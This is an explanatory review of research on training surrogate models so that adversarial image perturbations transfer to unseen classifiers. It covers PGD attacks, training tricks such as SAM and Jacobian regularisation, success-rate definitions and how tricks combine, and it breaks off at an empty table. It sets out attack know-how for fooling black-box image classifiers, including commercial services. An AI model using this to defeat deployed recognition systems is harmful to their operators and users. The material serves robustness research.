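# Combining surrogate training tricks for transferable adversarial examples: what the systematic studies found

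## What a transfer attack is and how surrogate training enters it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels. A person still sees a dog, but the classifier outputs "cat". The most direct way to find such a pattern is to use the model's weights to compute how its output depends on each pixel. This is called a white-box attack, and it requires full access to the model, which someone trying to fool a commercial image-recognition service does not have.

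Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, even between different architectures. A transfer attack exploits this by making an adversarial example on a model the attacker holds, the surrogate, and using it against a model they have never had access to, the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), surveyed 164 attacks of this and related kinds. They ranked having no interactive access to the target as the hardest setting, because the attacker cannot try an image, see the output and adjust.

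The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change an image. Most studies cap the change to each colour value of each pixel. These values run from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one change by at most 8 levels. Budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 are common.

Suppose the surrogate is a linear classifier on three pixels. It computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ plus a constant, and outputs "dog" when the score is positive and "cat" otherwise. On some image the score is 0.5. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, they can reduce the score most by lowering x₁, raising x₂ and lowering x₃, each by the full 0.1. The score falls by 0.6 to −0.1, and the surrogate outputs "cat". Now take a target, also linear, with weights 2, −3 and −1 and a score of 0.3 on the original image. The same changes lower its score by 0.4, again to −0.1,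 so the example transfers. If the target's weights were instead 2, 3 and −1, the changes would raise its score by 0.2, and it would still output "dog". The attacker cannot change the target's weights, but can change the surrogate's by training it differently.

### The attack loop

In a linear model the gradient (the list of slopes of the output with respect to each pixel) is the same everywhere, so one step does the job. A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, and attackers therefore take many small steps and recompute it each time:

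$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here f is the surrogate, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the label. The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope for each colour value, so every value moves by the same step size α. The operator Π then clips the result back into the set of images within ε of the original. Researchers call this loop iterative FGSM (for "fast gradient sign method") or projected gradient descent (PGD), especially the latter when it starts from a random point within ε of the original. To make the classifier output a chosen class, the attacker replaces y with that class and decreases the loss instead of increasing it.

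Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common settings, with a budget of 16/255, a step of 1.6/255, and 10 steps (300 for attacks aimed at a chosen class). With a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) as surrogate, the plain loop fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) on 36.5%, and ViT (a vision transformer) on 7.5%. The pattern the loop finds is therefore largely specific to the surrogate.

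Almost every comparison includes three additions to the loop. Momentum takes each step along a decaying sum of all the gradients so far, which steadies the direction. Input diversity randomly resizes the image and pads it back to full size before each gradient computation, so that the pattern does not depend on exact pixel positions. The third addition is attacking several surrogates at once, which forces the pattern to work on all of them. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the VGG-16 figure from 36.5% to 57.9%, and adding input diversity raised it to 71.0%. On ViT, the figure was 14.5% with momentum and 27.5% with both.

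At each step, the attack uses the surrogate f only to compute the gradient ∇ₓℓ(f(xₜ), y). Attack-side methods change how the attack processes this gradient, while training-side methods change f and therefore the gradient itself. Suya and colleagues call the training-side methods "surrogate refinement" and include adversarial training and early stopping among them. They also point out that an attacker who downloads a surrogate needs no training data, whereas one who trains a better surrogate needs many images from the target's training distribution. Researchers usually have these images because they train the surrogate and target on the same public data set.

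### How to count a success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack, which is much harder, has to make it output a class the attacker picked. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Using examples from a surrogate with standard training and a budget of 8/255, untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 target succeeded 79.9% of the time and targeted attacks 39.4%.

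Either rate also depends on which images are counted in the denominator, and the studies differ on this. Wang and colleagues divide the number of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies by the total number of adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues define a transfer more strictly, requiring both models to classify the clean image correctly and the altered one incorrectly. Suya and colleagues note that the evaluations they surveyed implicitly use correctly labelled images.

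Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. Before any attack, the target misclassifies 200 of them and, for simplicity, the surrogate misclassifies the same 200. The attacker alters all 1,000. The surrogate now fails on every image, and the target fails on the original 200 and 240 more. Counting over all adversarial examples gives 440 out of 1,000, or 44%. Counting only the images that both models originally classified correctly gives 240 out of 800, or 30%. Applying the strict definition of a transfer but still dividing by 1,000 gives 24% for the same attack. An attack that did nothing would score 20% by the first method and zero by the other two.

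Whether a success rate includes images the target already misclassified probably matters in practice for targets that resist attack. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a target trained on adversarial examples. Against it, a crude one-step attack scored 40.0%, the plain loop 39.7%, and the loop with momentum 40.6%. Against VGG-16, the same three attacks scored 54.6%, 36.5% and 57.9%. The nearly constant rate on the first target is what we would expect if it already misclassified about two in five clean images, since the benchmark's formula counts those as successes. The same caution applies to benchmarks that report the targets' average accuracy under attack instead of a success rate.

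A new training recipe changes the surrogate's clean accuracy, and so the set of images that both surrogate and target classify correctly. The CIFAR-10 surrogates of Zhang and colleagues ranged from 92.7% to 96.1% in test accuracy, so under the strict definition two surrogates in the same table are evaluated on slightly different test sets. The effect is at most a few points there, but it could be larger for recipes that sacrifice more accuracy.

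### The training choices

Standard training minimises the average loss on the training images, with none of the tricks below. The table shows what each trick changes. In the formulas, θ stands for the network's weights, L for the average training loss, λ for the strength of a penalty, and f(x) for the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

| Choice | What it does during training | Formula |
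|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Blends two images, and their labels, in the same random proportion b | $\tilde{x} = b x_i + (1-b) x_j$, and likewise for $\tilde{y}$ |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the two labels | $\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j$, with M a mask of zeros and ones |
| Cutout | Blanks out a random region and leaves the label alone | |
| Label smoothing | Moves a share p of the label's probability from the true class to the other m−1 classes | true class: $1-p$; every other class: $p/(m-1)$ |
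| Adversarial training | Fits the network to the worst altered version of each image within a training budget | $\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$ |
| Input gradient regularisation (IR) | Penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels | $\ell + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert$ |
| Input Jacobian regularisation (JR) | Penalises the slopes of all the logits with respect to the pixels | $\ell + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert_F$ |
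| Explicit gradient regularisation (ER) | Penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the weights | $L + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert^2$ |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | Lowers the loss at the worst point within a distance ρ of the current weights | $\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(\hat\theta)$ |
| Early stopping | Keeps the weights from an epoch before the end of training | |

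Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing all alter the training data. Cutout changes only the images, label smoothing changes only the labels, and Mixup and CutMix change both. Each has an adjustable strength. For example, Zhang and colleagues applied Mixup with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and on CIFAR-10 they used Cutout with maximum region sizes from 8 to 24 pixels a side, where 24 pixels is three quarters of the image's width.

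At each update, adversarial training runs a few steps of the attack against the current network (ten in the CIFAR-10 runs of Zhang and colleagues), then fits the network to the result. The training budget limits these perturbations and is easy to confuse with the attack budget, which limits the perturbations in the final attack. Zhang and colleagues measure the two differently. Their training budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change and ranges from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10, while their attack budget caps the change to each colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attack that moves every one by 4/255 produces a change of length about 0.87, near the top of the training range. The distinction matters because Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's finding concerns the training budget. They found that a small training budget makes a better surrogate than standard training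 does, and a large one makes a worse surrogate. Zhang and colleagues set out to explain this finding under the name "little robustness".

IR and JR are similar but not interchangeable. IR penalises the slope of one number per image, the loss for the correct label, while JR penalises the slope of every logit with respect to every colour value, a table of 10 × 3,072 entries for CIFAR-10. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is that table multiplied by the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label, so driving the table towards zero also drives the IR penalty towards zero. The reverse does not hold, because when the network is already right and confident, the gap is close to zero and the IR penalty is tiny however steep the logits are.

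ER and SAM work on the weights instead of the pixels. SAM approximates the nearby weights with the highest loss by taking a step of length ρ up the gradient. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. SAM's original purpose was to improve accuracy on unseen images. The studies test whether penalizing sharpness in weight space also changes how the network responds to pixels.

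Early stopping needs no formula and no extra computation. The attacker saves the network at intervals during training and uses an earlier save as the surrogate, often one with lower accuracy than the final network. This makes early stopping a direct alternative to the penalties, which all add computation to training.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

To explain why some recipes transfer better than others, Zhang and colleagues measure two properties of the surrogate. The first is input smoothness, which they define through the curvature of the loss:

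$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2 \ell_F(x,y))\big]$$

The Hessian ∇²ₓℓ describes how the gradient changes as each pixel changes, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A smaller σ, the average of λ_max over the data, means a smoother model. Earlier theory used a single worst-case constant for the whole input space. The average is easier to work with because researchers can estimate it from a sample of images.

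The reason to care about curvature shows in the second-order expansion of the loss around the clean image:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla_x \ell \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} \nabla_x^2 \ell \,\delta$$

The gradient at the clean image remains a good guide across the whole budget if the curvature is small, but with large curvature the gradient may point in a different direction a short distance away, and the attack then follows bends in the loss surface that are specific to this network. Doubling the budget doubles the part of the loss change due to the gradient and quadruples the part due to curvature, so smoothness should matter more at 16/255 than at 4/255.

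Gradient similarity, the other property, is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients on the same image:

$$S(F, G) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\lVert \nabla_x \ell_F \rVert_2 \, \lVert \nabla_x \ell_G \rVert_2}$$

A value of 1 means that the same direction is most damaging to both models, and 0 means that their gradients are at right angles. In the three-pixel example, the similarity is 0.79 for the target that the attack fooled and −0.07 for the other. The similarity between real networks is far below 0.79. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.141 between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target, both with standard training on CIFAR-10. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.141 is well above chance.

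An attacker can measure the smoothness of their own surrogate but not its similarity to an unknown target. Zhang and colleagues work around this by training many surrogates of one architecture with different recipes, comparing their gradients, and favouring recipes whose gradients agree with most of the others. They argue that this extends to other architectures because angles obey the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. With a cosine of 0.141, an angle of about 82 degrees, that guarantee is weak, and the argument depends more on the experiments than on the geometry. They also prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer that includes both smoothness and similarity.

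### Why the tricks need testing together

Each trick in the table can change both smoothness and similarity, and not always in the same direction, so the gains from separate tricks don't simply add up. Two tricks stack if combining them works better than using the better one alone, even if the combined gain is less than the sum of their separate gains, and they interfere if combining them works worse.

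Zhang and colleagues found that combining two surrogate training tricks can give a higher or lower success rate than the better trick alone. They ran untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 against a ResNet-50 target, with a budget of 4/255, and averaged the results over three training runs. The success rate was 54.3% with standard training, 76.1% with SAM, 74.2% with JR, and 83.1% with SAM and JR together. The combined gain of 28.8 points is larger than either separate gain (21.8 for SAM and 19.9 for JR) but well short of their sum, 41.7. IR, which is closely related to JR, gave 62.3% alone. SAM with IR gave 64.7%, more than 11 points below SAM alone.

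A paper that proposed SAM with IR and compared it only with standard training, or only with IR, could truthfully report an improvement. The interference appears only when the comparison also includes SAM alone. A larger budget would have hidden it too. At 16/255 against the same target, SAM reached 99.8%, IR 99.9% and the pair 100.0%, and scores that high leave little room for a combination to look better or worse than its parts. Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests, with small budgets, targeted attacks and resistant targets, for much the same reason.

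Testing every combination is impractical. Zhang and colleagues studied nine tricks (all those in the table except early stopping). If each could be off or at one of five strengths, there would be about ten million recipes, each needing its own training run. They tested two combinations, SAM with IR and SAM with JR, which they picked using smoothness and similarity.

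## Nine training tricks and two combinations, compared on small image sets

Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with each of the nine tricks at several strengths and ran the same attack from all of them against the same targets. After this comparison, they chose two pairs of tricks to combine. We can therefore compare each pair with each of its tricks alone and with standard training.

### The set-up

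On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 200 epochs, and the targets were ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception-V3 and DenseNet-121. The second data set, ImageNette, consists of ten classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection. Its images are 224 pixels a side, compared with 32 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNette surrogate was a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on the ten classes for 50 epochs. The targets were VGG-16, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and Xception. All the targets on both data sets are convolutional networks, and in the main comparison they all had standard training.

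The attack was PGD, both untargeted and targeted, with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. With four target models, this gives 24 success rates per recipe on each data set. Each rate is an average over three surrogates trained with different random seeds and has an error bar.

Eight of the tricks had five strengths each, and adversarial training had seven training budgets. Including standard training, there were 48 recipes and 144 surrogates per data set, before any combinations.

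Tuning a trick's strength on the target models makes it look better than it would for an attacker without access to them. For IR, JR, ER and SAM, Zhang and colleagues capped the strength so that every surrogate kept a clean accuracy above 90%, which requires no access to a target. For Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing, they report both the weakest and the strongest setting, so they could not select the more favorable one. For the other five tricks they report a single setting, and their description of the training gives no rule for choosing it. On CIFAR-10, the reported setting is the middle one of five for IR and SAM, the second weakest for JR and the second strongest for ER. On ImageNette, it is the weakest for both SAM and ER. If success rates on the targets guided these choices, the figures for the penalties are somewhat inflated.

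The targets influenced the choice of pairs. Zhang and colleagues say they combined SAM with an input penalty partly because SAM transferred better on CIFAR-10 and the input penalties better on ImageNette. They then tested the pairs on the same targets. With only two pairs, this can't have inflated the results much, but it departs from the strict black-box setting, in which the attacker never sees a target's output.

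### What each trick does alone

The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent, at a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNette. The accuracy column gives the clean test accuracy of one CIFAR-10 surrogate of each kind.

| Recipe | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, ImageNette | MobileNetV2, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.4 | 54.3 | 70.7 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
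| Mixup, weakest | 95.0 | 34.7 | 47.1 | 20.7 | 13.7 |
| Mixup, strongest | 96.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 11.5 | 8.1 |
| CutMix, weakest | 95.5 | 29.3 | 39.8 | 16.5 | 10.3 |
| CutMix, strongest | 95.9 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Cutout, weakest | 95.1 | 51.5 | 67.7 | 28.3 | 18.5 |
| Cutout, strongest | 95.8 | 37.7 | 49.5 | 25.1 | 17.3 |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 94.8 | 33.4 | 43.4 | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 94.4 | 32.8 | 40.8 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
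| Adversarial training | 94.3 | 59.0 | 65.3 | 52.1 | 59.3 |
| IR | 92.8 | 62.3 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| JR | 94.5 | 74.2 | 84.1 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| ER | 92.8 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 33.3 | 20.7 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 76.1 | 88.5 | 58.7 | 42.3 |

Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing greatly reduce transfer to every target, even at their weakest settings. Applying Mixup with a probability of 0.1 lowers the success rate against the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 by 20 points. Most of these tricks make a classifier more accurate, but the most accurate surrogate in the table, Mixup at full strength, is among the worst for transfer. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide for an attacker choosing a surrogate. Across all the CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between clean accuracy and success rate lies between −0.26 and 0.29, depending on target and budget. Of the data tricks, Cutout affects transfer least. At its weakest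 setting it makes almost no difference on ImageNette, and at larger budgets on CIFAR-10 it sometimes does a point better than standard training.

Adversarial training and the four penalties mostly raise transfer, and most of the exceptions involve the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121. This is the easiest of the four CIFAR-10 targets, so a standard surrogate already does well against it. At a budget of 4/255, the surrogates with adversarial training, IR and ER all did worse than the standard one. At 8/255, IR beats standard training (96.9% against 93.0%), but adversarial training is still slightly worse (92.2%). Targeted attacks from ER do worse than those from standard training even at 16/255 (76.6% against 85.4%).

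The ranking of the best tricks changes with the data set. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat IR in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons and all 12 targeted ones. It beat JR in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons but only 7 of 12 targeted ones. On ImageNette, SAM lost to JR in all 24 comparisons and to IR in 21. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single trick dominates, but they don't isolate the cause of the reversal. It could come from differences in architecture, image size or starting point between the two experiments, or from SAM's reported ImageNette setting, which was the weakest they tried. A stronger setting might have closed some of the gap.

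### Why a little adversarial training helps

Zhang and colleagues began by reproducing the little-robustness finding of Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon on both data sets. Transfer first improves and then gets worse as the training budget grows from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10, or from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. The best training budget depends on the data set and on the budget of the final attack.

Their explanation is that two effects pull against each other. The first is smoothness, and here they have a derivation. The loss in adversarial training splits into the ordinary loss and a penalty for how much the loss can rise nearby:

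$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y) = \ell(f(x), y) + \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y) - \ell(f(x), y)\Big]$$

If the clean image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero, and the bracket is approximately ½σε², where σ is the largest curvature at that image. Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, with a weight that grows as the square of the training budget. The local minimum is an idealisation, but a reasonable one, since the reported surrogates with adversarial training correctly classify all of their training images on CIFAR-10 and 96% on ImageNette. The measurements are consistent with this analysis, as curvature drops steeply at small training budgets and then levels off because the network is already very smooth.

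The second effect is that gradient similarity falls gradually as the training budget grows. Small budgets greatly increase smoothness and only slightly reduce similarity, but at large budgets smoothness stops improving while similarity keeps falling.

Zhang and colleagues say they have no good theoretical explanation for why similarity falls. They hypothesize that adversarial training shifts the training data away from the distribution that the target learned, and that the damaging directions for two networks are less similar when the networks are trained on different data. They tested this with Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing, which shift the data explicitly and by an adjustable amount. All four lowered similarity on CIFAR-10, and the three that change labels lowered it most. For a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target with standard training, similarity fell from 0.141 to 0.103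 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup.

This is decent evidence that changing the data reduces similarity. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, which leaves labels unchanged and alters images very differently from Cutout. At a small training budget, adversarial training barely changed similarity (0.139), so the explanation needs to hold at the large budgets.

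Label smoothing is the most informative of the four because it makes the surrogate steadily smoother on both data sets but still greatly reduces transfer, so smoothness can't be enough by itself. This also explains why label smoothing's success rates don't fall steadily as the smoothing gets stronger. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against the ResNet-50, the weakest setting reached 47.5% and the strongest 50.7%, both far below the 79.9% of standard training.

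Zhang and colleagues turned next to the four penalties because these leave the training data unchanged. They reasoned that the penalties would make the surrogates smoother and that keeping the same data should preserve similarity. IR and JR made the surrogates much smoother than ER and SAM did, especially on CIFAR-10. Yet IR almost never beats SAM on CIFAR-10, so smoothness alone does not determine transferability.

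### The lower bound

Their lower bound on the probability of transfer puts smoothness and similarity into one statement. It adapts an earlier proof by another group, and the current version corrects an error in their first one. Under the strict definition of a transfer, four events must happen together (both models right on the clean image, both wrong on the altered one). The probability that all four happen is at least one minus the sum of the probabilities that each fails:

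$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; 1 - \gamma_F - \gamma_G - \alpha - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - (1-\alpha)\big(c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}\big)}{\epsilon - c_G}$$

Here γ_F and γ_G are the clean error rates of the surrogate and target, and α is the chance that the attack fails on the surrogate. The fraction bounds the remaining failure, in which the altered image does not fool the target. S is the lowest similarity between the two models' gradients on any image in the data. c_F measures how far the altered image must move along the surrogate's gradient before the surrogate changes its answer, minus an allowance for curvature, so a smoother surrogate has a larger c_F. c_G is the same measure for the target. In this theorem, ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

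Transfer is more likely when the surrogate is accurate, the attack reliably fools it, its gradient points the same way as the target's, and its loss surface is smooth. Ordinary training and PGD easily provide accuracy and attack strength, so gradient similarity and smoothness are the properties worth working on.

However, the bound guarantees nothing for networks like these. The perturbation has length at most ε, so c_F cannot exceed ε if the attack works on the surrogate. If the target classifies even one clean image with near certainty, c_G cannot be meaningfully below zero. Even with the most favourable values, c_F = ε and c_G = 0, and an attack that never fails on the surrogate, the fraction is √(2 − 2S), which is below 1 only if S is above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.141 between standard networks, which makes the fraction 1.31 and the lower bound on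 the probability of transfer negative. Their best surrogate reaches 0.219, which also gives a negative bound. The theorem indicates the direction of each property's effect, but the evidence comes mainly from the measurements.

Smoothness and similarity predict the surrogates' success rates fairly well. In regressions, the two together account for 77% to 92% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette, and adding accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate improves the fit only slightly. Their relative importance depends on the attack budget. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the correlation of success with similarity falls from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rises from 0.54 to 0.75. This fits the second-order expansion, in which curvature matters more as the budget grows.

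This fit was made after the fact. The similarity figures come from gradients of the target models, which a real attacker does not have. The surrogates also include many trained with Mixup and CutMix, which do so much worse than the rest that any sensible explanation would seem to fit well.

### Choosing what to combine

Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of their own ResNet-18 surrogates. Surrogates trained with SAM agreed better with every other recipe than standard surrogates did. Those trained with IR, JR or adversarial training agreed very well with one another, presumably because all three act directly on how the network responds to pixels. IR and JR also gave the best smoothness. SAM therefore looked like the best source of similarity and the input penalties like the best source of smoothness, so SAM with IR and SAM with JR seemed the combinations to try. Zhang and colleagues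 did not test IR with JR, SAM with adversarial training, or any data trick with a penalty.

### SAM with JR: a pair that stacks

On CIFAR-10, SAM combined with JR beats both SAM alone and JR alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the other two, it ties with the better of them, at 99.9% and 100%.

Against the ResNet-50 at 4/255, the pair gains less than JR and SAM would together if their separate gains added up, but the size of the shortfall depends on how we add them. Adding the gains in percentage points predicts a success rate of 96.0%, and the pair reached 83.1%. Odds, the number of successes per failure, give a fairer comparison because each further percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Suppose each trick multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is the same as adding on the log-odds scale. The baseline odds are 54.3 to 45.7, or 1.19. JR raises them to 2.88, a factor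 of 2.42, and SAM raises them to 3.18, a factor of 2.68. Applying both factors predicts odds of 7.71, or a success rate of 88.5%, while the pair's actual odds are 4.92.

| Target, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | Standard | JR | SAM | SAM with JR | Expected, log-odds | Expected, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.3 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 88.5 | 96.0 |
| VGG-16 | 42.3 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
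| Inception-V3 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 74.5 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 101.9 |

Adding the JR and SAM gains in percentage points is unreliable, since it predicts an impossible 101.9% on DenseNet-121. When the gains are combined on the odds scale instead, the pair still falls 3 to 12 points short of the prediction on all four targets. Variation between random seeds doesn't explain the shortfall for the ResNet-50. If we move the baseline, JR and SAM figures by a full error bar each in the direction that lowers the prediction, the prediction is still 85.1%, against an observed 83.1% with an error bar of 0.6.

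The 100% ceiling does not explain the shortfall either, because the pair also falls short in targeted attacks at 4/255, where success rates are much lower. Against the ResNet-50, these attacks succeed 18.3% of the time from a standard surrogate, 38.6% with JR and 35.0% with SAM. Adding the two gains in percentage points predicts 55.3% for the pair, and adding them in log-odds predicts 60.2%, but the pair reached 44.2%.

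The likely reason is that SAM and JR have partly overlapping effects. Alone, JR raises similarity to the VGG-16 target by 0.044 and SAM by 0.055, but together they raise it by 0.078, less than the sum of 0.099. Both also make the surrogate smoother, and the benefit of added smoothness levels off, as it does with adversarial training.

The size of the gain over SAM is less certain than one table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues reran the same attack as the baseline for another experiment, SAM reached 76.8% and the pair 81.2% against the ResNet-50, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 7.0. The pair still beat SAM on all four targets.

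### SAM with IR: a pair that interferes

SAM with IR did worse than SAM alone on every target on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, although by the same reasoning it should have worked as well as the other combination. It lost 11.4 points against the ResNet-50, 6.1 against VGG-16, 16.1 against Inception-V3 and 23.1 against DenseNet-121. On DenseNet-121, the pair's 65.4% is also below the 70.7% of standard training, so an attacker would have done better with neither trick. The error bars here are 2 points or less.

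SAM and IR together perform almost the same as IR alone, with success rates only 1.7 to 2.6 points higher on all four targets. SAM alone raises similarity to the VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196, but adding IR lowers it to 0.153, close to the 0.139 of IR alone. IR removes about four fifths of SAM's gain, whereas JR preserves that gain and adds to it.

The difference between SAM with IR and SAM with JR could come from the strength of the penalties rather than from IR being a poor match for SAM. The reported IR surrogate loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy in becoming smoother, while the reported JR surrogate loses none. SAM with IR has 92.7% accuracy, level with IR alone and 2.5 points below SAM alone. The IR penalty may have been too strong, and a lighter one might have combined with SAM as JR did.

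The published settings don't settle this because they list strengths only for the single tricks. Ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates* (an entry in an index of open-source software) reproduces part of the study's released code, where the example command for the pair uses a SAM radius of 0.1 and an IR strength of 0.1. The SAM radius matches its reported single-trick setting, and the IR strength is a fifth of its own. The example commands may be only illustrations, since the one for JR uses 0.05 and the reported JR surrogate used 0.0001. If the pair did use an IR strength of 0.1, the interference occurred with a light penalty, which weakens the objection about strength. Either way, two pairs at one strength each are too few to show whether SAM and IR conflict in general.

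Larger budgets change the picture, as the results against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 show:

| Attack | Standard | IR | SAM | SAM with IR | SAM with JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 76.1 | 64.7 | 83.1 |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 79.9 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 92.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 18.3 | 25.7 | 35.0 | 28.6 | 44.2 |
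| Targeted, 8/255 | 39.4 | 70.8 | 74.7 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 55.7 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 |

In the untargeted rows, the interference disappears at 8/255 because four of the five recipes are already above 95% and have little room to improve.

The targeted results are more informative because SAM leaves room for improvement there even at 16/255. SAM with IR overtakes SAM alone at 8/255, and at 16/255 it also overtakes SAM with JR. This agrees with the correlations, in which smoothness matters more as the budget grows, since IR gives up similarity for smoothness. For DenseNet-121 the reversal comes later, and at 8/255 targeted attacks from SAM with IR still trail those from SAM alone by 9.2 points.

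Over all 24 CIFAR-10 comparisons, SAM with IR beats the better of SAM and IR alone in 12, ties in one and loses in 11, including all eight at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues write that the two pairs "generally perform the best in both datasets", and their slides say that the best surrogate is always one of the two. The CIFAR-10 results support the slides' claim. SAM with JR came first on every target at both 4/255 and 8/255, and at 16/255 one of the two pairs always came first or tied for first. But SAM with IR is not a safe choice at 4/255, where it did worse than SAM alone and JR alone on every target.

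### Random seeds on ImageNette

SAM and IR stack on ImageNette, although they can interfere on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 the combination averages 72.5% against VGG-16, compared with 62.5% for IR alone and 58.7% for SAM alone. Against MobileNetV2 it reaches 78.5%, compared with 65.2% for the better single trick. In 24 comparisons on ImageNette, the combination never trails the better single trick by more than a fraction of a point, and it has no losses at 4/255 like those on CIFAR-10.

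The stacking result is uncertain because the IR surrogates vary a lot between seeds. The error bars on those two IR averages are 14.3 and 16.4 points, and those on the pair are 10.9 and 9.5. On VGG-16, the pair gains 10 points over IR, which is less than the error bar on either. On CIFAR-10, where the surrogates are trained from scratch, the error bars for IR are about 2 points at most, so the evidence for interference there is much stronger than the evidence for stacking here.

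SAM with JR is steadier. Against VGG-16 at 8/255 it reached 76.6 ± 5.6%, compared with 68.5 ± 2.1% for JR alone, so the error bars do not quite overlap. They do overlap on MobileNetV2 (73.1% against 67.6%) and Xception (65.9% against 56.0%). The combination beats the better of its two components on every target at every budget. These wins are not independent evidence, though, because the same three surrogates produce all 24 rates, and one lucky seed would raise the whole row.

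Variation between seeds also makes the ranking of the single tricks less certain. JR's lead over SAM on ImageNette is well outside the error bars, at 68.5% against 58.7% on VGG-16 and 67.6% against 42.3% on MobileNetV2. IR clearly beats SAM on MobileNetV2, but its lead on VGG-16 is 3.8 points and its error bar there is 14.3. Three seeds are too few to choose between the two combinations on this data set. SAM with JR is ahead on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 at 8/255 and SAM with IR is ahead on MobileNetV2 and Xception, but the margins are 1 to 5 points and most of the error bars are between 5 and 11.

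## The same surrogates under other attacks, targets and commercial services

Every comparison so far used plain PGD against convolutional networks with standard training. Zhang and colleagues also tried stronger attacks, attacked targets trained in other ways, repeated part of the work with vision transformers, and sent altered images to three commercial image-recognition services. SAM with JR, the steadier of their two combinations, keeps its lead in only some of these tests.

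### Better training against a stronger attack

An attacker with a standard surrogate can add momentum and input diversity without training anything. Zhang and colleagues compared this option with retraining on CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates, in per cent, against the ResNet-50 target, from the rerun mentioned earlier rather than the main comparison.

| Surrogate | PGD, untargeted 4/255 | With momentum | With momentum and input diversity | PGD, targeted 8/255 | With momentum | With momentum and input diversity |
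|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
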